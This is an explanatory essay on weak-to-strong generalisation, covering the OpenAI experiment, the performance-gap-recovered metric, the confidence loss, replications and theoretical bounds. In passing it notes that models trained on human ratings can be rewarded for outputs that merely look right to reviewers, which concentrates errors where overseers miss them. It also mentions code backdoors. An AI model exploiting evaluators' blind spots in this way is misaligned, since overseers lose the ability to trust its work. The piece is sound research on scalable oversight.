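# Does weak-to-strong generalisation scale to complex, open-ended tasks?

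## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and what would it mean for it to scale?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable AI model on the judgements of a less capable one. The less capable model, called the weak supervisor or weak teacher, labels a set of examples with answers, some of which are wrong. The more capable model, called the strong student, learns from these weak labels. The student often ends up performing better than its teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both the term and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were mainly concerned with human supervision, so the weak model in their experiment stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

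### Where human feedback runs out

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted until it predicts the next fragment of text well. Most of its abilities come from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose, such as answering questions helpfully. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers usually first train a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of paired responses to predict which response they prefer. Its predictions supply the scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

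Training on human comparisons works well while the people comparing can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI system that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer cannot reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether the system answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Reviewers can still give ratings, and the model will still adapt to them, but it is now rewarded for whatever looks right to them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that this kind of pressure concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

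The million-line program was hypothetical in 2023, but in May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines, the work took eleven days, and the resulting change added more than a million lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) attributes his confidence in the new code largely to an existing test suite with a million assertions and to separate AI reviewers instructed to find faults. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so his account is not independent. The translation could be checked because the new program had to behave like the old one. Without the old program and its tests, a reviewer would be back in the position that worried Burns and colleagues.

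### The three-step experiment

Ideally, researchers would study people supervising a system that outperforms them in every area. They cannot do this yet, so they replace the people with a small model. The following procedure works for any task that has a set of examples and a way of scoring answers.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Then run it on examples from outside its training set and keep its answers. These are the weak labels.
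2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and its training includes none of the correct answers.
3. Fine-tune the same large model, from the same starting point, on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task when its training data is sound.

Burns and colleagues split each language benchmark dataset in half, keeping related questions in the same half. They trained the small teacher model on one half and collected its predictions on the other. The predictions were probabilities (70 per cent "correct", for example), so the labels preserved some information about the teacher's uncertainty. The simplest version of the second step, naive fine-tuning, trains the student on every weak label without trying to correct any of them.

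The researchers then score all three models on held-out questions and compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, which gives a PGR of 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher and above 1 if it beats the ceiling.

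PGR is easy to misread because it is a share of a gap. The student in the example has a PGR of 0.6 but still gets 28 questions in 100 wrong. A teacher at 78, a student at 79.2 and a ceiling at 80 would also give 0.6, with a gain of only 1.2 points. An error of half a point in measuring that student's score would move the PGR by 0.25, compared with 0.025 in the first example, where the gap is wider. So it helps to know the three underlying scores as well as the ratio. PGR is still in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, recently used it at Anthropic with a teacher of half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student of four billion.

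### Elicitation instead of teaching

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the finding counterintuitive because training pushes the student to fit the weak labels, yet the student does more than imitate them. This raises the question of where the extra accuracy comes from.

The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the ability, and weak supervision gets the model to use it (elicitation) rather than teaching it something new. OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), expresses the hope that a strong pretrained model does not need to learn the task from scratch, so the supervisor only has to draw out latent knowledge. For example, a model that can write complicated code can presumably also tell whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. Weak labels contain errors, but together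 they may still be enough to indicate which task the model is being trained to do.

Weak-to-strong generalisation requires the strong model to have the relevant ability already, because elicitation can't bring out an ability the model did not gain in pretraining. Training must also lead the model to use that ability rather than some other pattern that fits the labels. For example, the model could learn to predict the weak teacher's answers, including its mistakes, which would fit the weak labels better than correct answers would.

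Burns and colleagues most want to elicit a model's ability to judge whether an action endangers anyone, whether a statement is true, or whether code contains a backdoor. These are yes-or-no questions, however complicated the action, statement or code, and a model that answered them reliably could serve as a reward model for training other systems. This is a fair defence of experiments on simple classification, which can otherwise seem remote from something as complex as a million-line program. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, also reduces the problem to two-way classification in which nobody has access to the ground truth. He prefers to think about supervising hard tasks rather than smarter agents.

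This defence is limited, though. The 2023 models mostly classified short benchmark questions, which are nothing like a large program. Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use it to train another model. A reward model that is usually right may fail once another model searches for outputs that it scores highly, and they list testing this as future work.

### Four things that "scale" can mean

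Scaling may mean that weak-to-strong generalisation still works with a larger student. Developers keep building larger models, so a method that worked only on small ones would be of little use. A larger student probably has more ability for supervision to draw out, but it may also be better at copying its teacher.

They may instead mean a wider gap between the two models, which is different from a larger student. If researchers enlarge only the student, the gap grows too, but if they enlarge both models together, the student can become very large while the gap stays the same. Burns and colleagues used models that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and found that whether a wider gap helped or hurt depended on the task. Nobody knows how wide a gap would matter in practice. In their plan for using the method, Burns and colleagues suppose that it might need to bridge about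 four orders of magnitude, assuming that the first systems able to automate safety research will be only moderately superhuman.

Third, scaling can mean working on longer and harder tasks. A weak label for a yes-or-no question is a single judgement. For a maths problem it might be a page of working, and for an AI agent's task it might be a record of fifty actions, any one of which can be a mistake that spoils the rest.

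The fourth is about tasks without a checkable answer. A task is checkable if a fixed rule determines whether the result is right or wrong, such as whether a number matches or a test passes. An open-ended task, such as giving advice, writing an essay or planning research, has many acceptable outputs and no such rule. Even a short task can be open-ended, such as writing two sentences of advice on whether to leave a job, while the enormous Bun translation was largely checkable.

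Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and the others "fuzzy", and divide the fuzzy ones by how well people can judge them. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy on their account, because it is hard to spell out what makes the answer right, but people judge it easily. They put ordinary writing in the same group, and they think that models write well because human feedback on writing is fairly reliable. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Supervision can therefore work without clear criteria, but weak-to-strong training on fuzzy tasks depends on whether the supervisor's errors are systematic, because a student can learn a consistent error as easily as a fact.

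### From yes-or-no questions to open-ended work

The experiments can be roughly ordered by how much the model has to produce and how reliably anyone can mark it, starting with two-way classification. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language benchmarks to this form. They split each multiple-choice question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer for the model to accept or reject, and balanced the items so that guessing would score 50 per cent. Their reward-modelling task is also a two-way choice, since the model predicts which of two chat responses a person preferred.

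The next kind of task requires a single move or short answer. In the same paper's chess puzzles, the model has to produce a move itself, and the weak label is the move to which the small model gives the highest probability. Some puzzles take several moves to solve, but only the first counts.

Another kind of task requires long reasoning but has a checkable answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is a typical example. Its experiment uses GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, with open models of about seven billion parameters or fewer producing the labels and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the student. A rule can check the final number but not the working, which may be faulty even when the number is right.

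The next kind of task requires a model to take many steps in an environment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trains students on interactive tasks such as ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The teacher supplies whole sequences of actions, and the environment returns a reward that measures how far the attempt succeeded.

Open-ended work stands at the far end, and the 2023 paper left even "complicated generative tasks" to later research.

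Tasks on the same subject can fall at different places in this order. Wen and colleagues test models on maths and coding, but the model only judges whether a given solution is correct, so both tasks are two-way classification. In chat preference tasks, the responses are open-ended writing, but the label is a choice between two of them. A good result therefore shows that the student can predict people's preferences, not that it can write a good response or that the preferred response was the better one.

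### The missing answer key

The standard experiment uses ground truth to train the weak supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score every model on the test set. Ground truth is easy to get on a checkable task, but the weak supervisor is often unnecessary there. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods, and on the coding dataset some agents wrote tests, ran the solutions and took the labels from the results, without using the weak supervisor or the strong student. Checkable tasks stand in for tasks where nobody can do this, and how well they do so is a large question of its own.

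Open-ended work has no answer key to use in those three places, so nobody can calculate PGR for it. Burns and colleagues say that ground truth will be missing for tasks that people cannot evaluate, and that they allowed themselves to use it for scientific purposes. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that if nobody can evaluate performance on the true task, nobody can directly measure whether training has generalised to it.

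Researchers can use a substitute for ground truth, most commonly human preference, as in the 2023 reward-modelling task. A PGR of 1 would then mean that the student predicts the raters' choices, including their mistakes, as well as a model trained on those choices. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two firmer options. One is to use tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, with the non-expert as supervisor. The other is to use research problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training data ends. Both provide a real standard, but only for work that someone can already mark.

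## What did the first experiments find as the gap between models grew?

OpenAI's December 2023 study used three kinds of task with answers already known: language benchmark questions, chess puzzles, and pairs of chat responses labelled with the one a person preferred. In nearly every pairing of teacher and student, the student outperformed its teacher. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language benchmarks but less of it in chess. On chat preferences, students of every size recovered very little.

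### How the study varied the gap

Burns and colleagues used a series of base models (models with pretraining but no fine-tuning) from the GPT-4 family. The models shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so they differed mainly in size. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The researchers describe some of the smaller models as "GPT-2-level" for comparison, but the series does not include the models that OpenAI released as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

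The 22 language datasets cover ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one statement follows from another, among other subjects. The researchers trained students on the weak labels for up to two epochs, or passes through the training data. In chess, they trained the teacher on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. The models received each puzzle as the list of moves that led to the position. Pretraining for all the models had included games by fairly strong players, but the moves in those games were not always the best ones.

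For chat preferences, the researchers used the private data that ChatGPT's reward models were trained on. Each model scored the two responses in a pair separately, and the researchers converted the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the second. Students trained on this data for one pass.

The researchers repeatedly checked their methods against ground truth during development, which can favour methods that happen to suit particular tests. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. Outsiders still cannot repeat the experiment at full size, because OpenAI released its code but not the GPT-4 base models or the preference data. The plots also identify the language datasets only by shuffled numbers, so readers cannot tell which subjects had good results.

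### Three tasks, three trends

With naive fine-tuning, results were best on the language benchmarks. Even with very weak teachers, far larger students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with student size and with teacher size. A larger student widens the gap and a larger teacher narrows it, so these results suggest that a more capable model helps in either role, not that a wide gap is good in itself. The median PGR was only about 25 per cent with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the widest gap in the study.

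One reason for the good results may be that the large models needed little help with these tasks. On seven of them, the researchers put five correctly answered examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. For the largest models, this was often about as good as fine-tuning on the correct answers. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest models did at least as well as naively fine-tuned students. If a large model can recognise the task from a few flawed examples, the thousands of weak labels in the main experiment were more than it needed.

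In chess, PGR was above 40 per cent for some teacher-student pairs of similar size and close to zero with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, it fell as the student grew. PGR can fall even if larger students play no worse, because the ceiling also rises with student size. Suppose a teacher solves 30 per cent of the puzzles, its student solves 38 per cent, and the same student trained on correct moves solves 50 per cent, which is the ceiling. PGR is then 40 per cent. If a larger student also solves 38 per cent but has a ceiling of 70 per cent, PGR drops to 20 per cent. The actual accuracy curves flattened in roughly this way.

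Burns and colleagues also gave the puzzles to models with no puzzle training. Some strong students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without puzzle training. In those cases, weak supervision suppressed an ability that the model would have shown by default. PGR does not capture this because its formula includes the performance of the teacher and the ceiling but not that of the untrained student.

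Results were worst on chat preferences, where students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the performance gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. Narrowing the size gap had solved the problem in chess, but not here. This result matters most for open-ended tasks because the data came from the kind of conversation people have with a chat model. The students did this poorly even though they only had to choose between two responses.

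Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work. They list the contrast between results on language benchmarks and reward modelling as unexplained. Part of the explanation may be that preference labels reflect the standards of particular raters, such as how much they value brevity or caution. A model trained on the real labels can learn those standards from the data, but one trained on a weak teacher's guesses has to infer them using general knowledge from pretraining, which may not be enough. If so, some of the missing 90 per cent was never latent in the student, and no elicitation method could have recovered it.

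### Learning the teacher's mistakes

The students in this study overfitted by learning their teacher's typical mistakes, which made them worse on new questions too. This could happen before they had finished a single pass through the training examples, whereas overfitting usually means that a model memorises its examples, often after many passes.

On the preference data, students with a much weaker teacher often improved at first, then declined well before the end of the epoch. Students close to their teacher in size typically kept improving. To measure the effect of this decline, the researchers tracked test accuracy against the true labels and chose the best point to stop training. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the final model and by 10 points over a model stopped according to its agreement with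 the weak labels. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The procedure can't be used where ground truth is missing, but it shows that many students performed better earlier in training than at the end.

The students also appear to have copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In naive fine-tuning, students agreed with their teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right on 70 questions in 100 and the student gives the same answer on 80, they must share at least 10 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging for scaling, though human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate.

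Collecting more weak labels can make the copying worse. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that fit unlimited weak labels perfectly would reproduce its teacher, giving a PGR of zero. Later work supports this concern. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple neural network learning from an even simpler one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could then make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

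### Letting the student disagree

The most successful remedy was an extra term in the training objective, called the auxiliary confidence loss. It rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even where that prediction contradicts the weak label. The objective for one example is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the probability that the student assigns to "correct", w is the weak label, and h is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a predicted probability moves away from its target. The weight α determines how much the student's own view counts. Because both terms apply to the same prediction f, they can be combined into one:

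L = CE(f, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

In effect, the method replaces the weak label with a blend of that label and the student's own answer. Suppose the teacher gives a candidate answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, while the student currently leans towards "correct", so h is 1. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Naive fine-tuning would have used 0.3 as the target, so the blend changes it from "probably incorrect" to "probably correct".

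If the weight α is 0.5, the target for a student that leans towards "correct" can't fall below 0.5, even if the teacher is certain that the answer is wrong. If α is 0.1, the target in the example would be 0.37, which still favours the teacher's answer. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore dominate at the start, while the student is still learning what the task is, and the student's own predictions count for more later. The danger is that a student that starts off wrong will become more confident in its mistakes.

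On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR for the widest gap from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling even with the smallest teacher. The students also copied fewer errors, and in a few cases they matched the ground truth better than they matched the labels they trained on. Using the ground truth to choose when to stop training added only about 5 points of PGR for wide gaps, compared with 15 under naive fine-tuning, which suggests the loss prevented much of the overfitting.

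The benefits depended on the size of the gap and on the task. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. In OpenAI's announcement of the study, Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

Its design also makes it hard to apply to open-ended work. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as "correct", to stop the student from drifting towards a single answer for everything. That suits benchmarks balanced between two answers, but they write that this balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers. An essay or a research plan has no short list of possible answers to balance. They also tried a variant that multiplies the teacher's and student's probabilities, which they thought might be adaptable to tasks where the model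 generates text. It beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks in early tests but did much worse than the main version.

### Passing supervision up a chain of models

Another remedy, called bootstrapping, replaces one wide gap with several narrow ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, so each chain had three rounds of training, each with 50,000 new puzzles.

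Chess was the natural place to try bootstrapping, because students there recovered a good share of the gap when it was narrow but little when it was wide. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the student grew, as hoped, instead of levelling off as it had under naive fine-tuning. The improvement was greatest for the largest students.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on chat preferences. The naive results explain why. A chain helps when each small step recovers much more of its gap than one large step would. Wide gaps were not a particular handicap on the language tasks, so there was little to gain from smaller steps. On chat preferences, even narrow gaps gave poor results, so dividing a wide gap into narrower ones did not help. Anyone hoping to supervise a very capable system through a series of intermediate ones would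 therefore first need to know that a single small step works well on the task in question.

### Familiarising the student with the task

The preference task needed a different method. Burns and colleagues suspected that the student had difficulty identifying the intended task because the relevant concept was not prominent enough in its internal representations. Earlier research had found that a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive, without any labels. Burns and colleagues therefore trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference data before giving it any weak labels. They call this generative fine-tuning.

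The student saw both good and bad responses without being told which one people had preferred, so this step should not have revealed the answers. Burns and colleagues note that it may have helped indirectly, because people or stronger models had written some of the responses. A student supervised by people on a superhuman task would have no such examples to learn from.

Generative fine-tuning also improves the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave it the same extra step to keep the comparison fair. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points against this higher ceiling. When they also stopped training at the point where the model scored best on ground truth, PGR reached roughly 30 to 40 per cent, comparable to the results on the other two tasks.

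This is the study's best figure for preferences, but it depends on information that would not be available in a real application. Without it, the method recovered less than half of the gap. The combined result is better read as a sign that the student can do more than it does after naive training.

The paper also lists many techniques that did not help, including stronger limits on the size of the student's weights, averaging the weights over training, updating only a small part of the model, adding random noise to the labels, and training the student to answer consistently when a question is reworded. The researchers did not tune all of these carefully, so they do not rule out that some would work with more effort.

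### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. The teacher was Qwen1.5, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3, with eight billion. These models come from different developers, whereas OpenAI's all belonged to one family. The group tried 25 datasets and set aside four on which teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. The student outperformed its teacher on each of the other 21, so the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. However, EleutherAI's standard set-up included the confidence loss, so this was not purely a test of naive fine-tuning.

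EleutherAI then found that the confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were too inconsistent to be statistically significant (p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 on two tests). This is consistent with OpenAI's finding. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on OpenAI's graph, and the confidence loss had made little difference there either. By the group's rule of thumb, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so its student used about 256 times as much compute as its teacher. The range in the OpenAI study was far larger, at ten-million-fold.

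Most other modifications failed. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, even though a student that is better than its teacher should produce better labels. Training only on examples the student was unsure about brought no consistent improvement either. The researchers also fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the student's internal activity and used them to predict answers, replace weak labels or remove suspicious ones. These experiments generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, with occasional exceptions.

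EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is possible, but failed attempts to improve on it are weak evidence, particularly when they used only one pair of models. EleutherAI also warns that larger models may respond differently. Because the results varied so much between datasets, it concludes that someone has to verify whether a student has generalised as intended, which requires a more reliable source of answers than the weak supervisor.

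### What later work has changed

Later experiments have made the confidence loss look less dependable, even across wide gaps. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trained Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, on labels from two teachers, the original GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It used three datasets from the 2023 study: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense reading comprehension).

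| Teacher and dataset | Teacher accuracy (%) | Naive student (%) | Student with confidence loss (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR, naive → confidence loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 | 46 → 61 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 | 4 → −11 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 | 21 → 27 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 45 → 59 |
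| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 | 18 → 33 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 21 → 21 |

With GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence loss helped on two datasets but left the student performing worse than its teacher on BoolQ. This may be because the student's own predictions began to outweigh the labels before it had worked out the task, but the experiment does not test that explanation. With the better teacher, the same method helped on BoolQ.

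In Lang and colleagues' SciQ results, PGR alone does not show the benefit of a stronger teacher. Naive students recovered almost the same share of the performance gap with either teacher (46 and 45 per cent), but their accuracy was 88.1 per cent with the stronger teacher and 77.9 per cent with GPT-2.

Work on aligning models with preferences suggests that the size of the gap matters there too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), students with about seven billion parameters improved considerably more when their teacher was about the same size than when it had 1.5 billion. Pairing a larger student with a larger teacher still helped, as gains were greater when a three-billion-parameter model taught a seven-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model taught a three-billion one. The paper used its own training method, so these results do not directly extend OpenAI's curves, but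 they resemble OpenAI's findings on chess more than those on language benchmarks.

The confidence loss also doesn't seem to fail on all preference data. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) applied it to GPT-2 series models, which are tiny by current standards, using data about which responses are less harmful, and found a slight improvement. Reversing the roles of the student's and the teacher's probabilities in the cross-entropy penalty gave better results. Newer methods are still compared with naive training on weak labels, and in 2026 Anthropic included it among the four baselines that it tuned by hand.

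The biggest revision concerns reward models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In one set of experiments the teacher was a Llama model with one billion parameters and the student was one with eight billion. In another they were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and eight billion. With both naive fine-tuning and the confidence loss, the students often came close to the ceiling on new examples from the same dataset. Taken alone, this looks far better than the 10 per cent reported in 2023.

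The gaps to be recovered were sometimes tiny, and one student had a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent. A student that scored 1.23 points above its teacher would have that PGR if the ceiling were only 0.08 points above the teacher. When the ceiling is barely better than the teacher, reaching it is little evidence about whether weak supervision can bring out much greater abilities.

Le and colleagues also found that a student's advantage over its teacher could shrink or disappear on a different dataset about the same quality. The student with the very high PGR had learned from one harmlessness dataset, and it did slightly worse than its weak teacher on another. A naive student trained on that second dataset, Anthropic Harmless, beat its teacher by 1.48 points on new examples from it, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, the third harmlessness dataset. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes the student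 rely more on features of one dataset, such as its style of response, and less on general knowledge about what people prefer. They added a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations, which gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, a Qwen student trained with the penalty on one helpfulness dataset still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on another.

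## Why can a student do better than its teacher, and what limits the gain?

Elicitation alone does not explain why wrong labels do so little harm. Several groups have proved results about this for simplified models. In most of these results, the student copies only the teacher's errors that it can easily reproduce.

### Errors the student cannot express

Suppose two essays both deserve 3 marks out of 5, and a weak teacher gives them 3.6 and 2.6. The student's pretrained representation doesn't distinguish between the two essays, so it has to give them the same mark. The closest it can get to the teacher's marks is 3.1 for each. The student is then wrong by only 0.1 on each essay, while the teacher was wrong by 0.6 and 0.4, even though the student was trained only to match the teacher.

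Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a general inequality. They measure error as the average squared difference from the correct answer. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its teacher's. Under certain assumptions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

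In the essay example, the teacher's error is (0.36 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.26 and the misfit is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25, so the student's error is 0.26 − 0.25 = 0.01. If a teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof is short. Let t be the teacher's prediction, s the student's, and y the correct answer. Since t − y = (t − s) + (s − y), squaring both sides and averaging gives:

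mean (t − y)² = mean (t − s)² + mean (s − y)² + 2 · mean (t − s)(s − y)

The first three terms are the teacher's error, the misfit and the student's error, so the inequality holds unless the last term is negative. If it were negative, moving the student's predictions slightly towards the correct answers would also bring them closer to the teacher's. But training has already found the predictions closest to the teacher's, so no such move exists.

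This argument needs four assumptions:

- The answer is a number, and squared difference is the right measure of error.
- The student chooses from a convex set of predictors, which means that a blend of any two predictors in the set is also in the set. This is true if the pretrained part of the network stays fixed and training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- One of the predictors in the set is exactly correct.
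- Training finds the predictor that disagrees least with the teacher over all possible examples, and not just over a sample.

The limit holds for any teacher. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the best available predictor has a small error ε and the student sees only n examples. This adds one term to the limit that grows with the square root of ε and another that shrinks with the fourth root of n. Halving the second term takes sixteen times as many examples.

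These extra terms mattered in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained one student with each of eight teachers to predict properties of molecules. On a dataset called Lipop, the teacher with the smallest error minus misfit produced the best student, but that student's error was 1.07, above the simple inequality's limit of 0.90. On a second dataset, the calculated limit for the best student was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error. On a third, choosing by the same rule gave a student with an error of 5.00 when another had 3.84. The inequality is therefore a rough guide to which teacher to use, but a poor estimate of how good the student will be.

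Disagreement also does not show which model is right. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the better model taught the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The inequality does not apply here, because none of the predictors available to the worse model is correct. But someone without the correct answers would see the same disagreement whether the student had gained or lost accuracy.

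*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the penalty that most weak-to-strong experiments use. Convexity is still a problem, because blending two large neural networks does not generally give a network of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student be a blend of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows, whereas ordinary experiments train a single student.

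### Errors that similar examples outvote

A second explanation suits classification better. Suppose five favourable film reviews say much the same thing in different words, and the teacher labels four positive and one negative. A student that treats the five alike has to give them all the same label. Labelling them all positive matches the teacher on four reviews, while labelling them all negative matches it on only one, so training favours "positive". The student then gets all five right, one more than the teacher.

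Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan call this pseudo-label correction in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). (This is not the Lang whose 2025 results appear in the table above.) If the teacher was unsure about a sixth, similar review and left it unlabelled, the student will probably label it positive too, which they call coverage expansion. Voting can also add errors. If the teacher had labelled three of the five reviews negative, the student would have got all five wrong. The theory assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the examples it labels in each class, but such a teacher can still be wrong about most of a particular cluster.

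The theorem has two main conditions. The first is robustness, which means that the student usually gives the same label to an example and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text. The second is expansion, which means that enough of the examples the teacher mislabelled are neighbours of examples it labelled correctly. A number c sets how many are enough. If the student is both right and robust on some share of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples must include more than c times that share of the mislabelled ones. For example, if c is 0.8 and the student is right and robust on 90 per cent of the correctly labelled examples, their neighbours include more than 72 per cent of the mislabelled ones. Robustness means the student will usually label those neighbours correctly too.

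For a student that fits the weak labels reasonably well, the resulting limit within one class is:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + r · 2α/(1 − 2α)

Here α is the teacher's error rate, D is the share of examples on which student and teacher disagree, and r is the share on which the student is not robust. Suppose α and D are both 0.2 and c is 0.8. A fully robust student then has an error rate of at most 0.16, slightly below its teacher's 0.2. If the student is not robust on 5 per cent of examples, the limit rises to about 0.19, which removes most of the guaranteed gain.

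Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", chose positive or negative according to which appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representations. On negative reviews, the teacher's error rate was 0.11 and the student's was 0.04 in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the teacher's was 0.33 and the student's was 0.35, so the student did not improve on the teacher. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The calculated limits on the student's error were 0.05 and 0.37, and only the limit for negative reviews was below the teacher's error rate. On reviews without a label, the student's worst error rates were 0.16 and 0.29, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

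The theory predicted a failure as well as a success, which is encouraging. However, the researchers could only approximate the expansion, because the exact worst case is too hard to compute. They also had GPT-4 write some of the neighbouring reviews and told it to include the word that would produce the correct label.

### What pretraining contributes

Both explanations depend on the student representing its examples well. It must encode the two essays as equivalent or the five reviews as similar before it receives any weak labels, and pretraining is the obvious source of these representations.

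Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a task in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in the data. For example, a review's score might depend only on how favourable it is. Training is meant to turn the student's own direction towards the correct one. If the data has d dimensions, a random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the correct one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For difficult targets, and with a number of examples proportional to d, training barely improves on this starting point even when all the labels are correct, so the student remains worse than any teacher with a moderate grasp of the task.

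In this model, pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled data varies most. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, the student starts where the correct answer influences training more than the teacher's errors do. The student's error falls at first and then levels off. Part of the remaining error is proportional to the square of the teacher's bias. More training does not remove this part, but halving the bias cuts it to a quarter.

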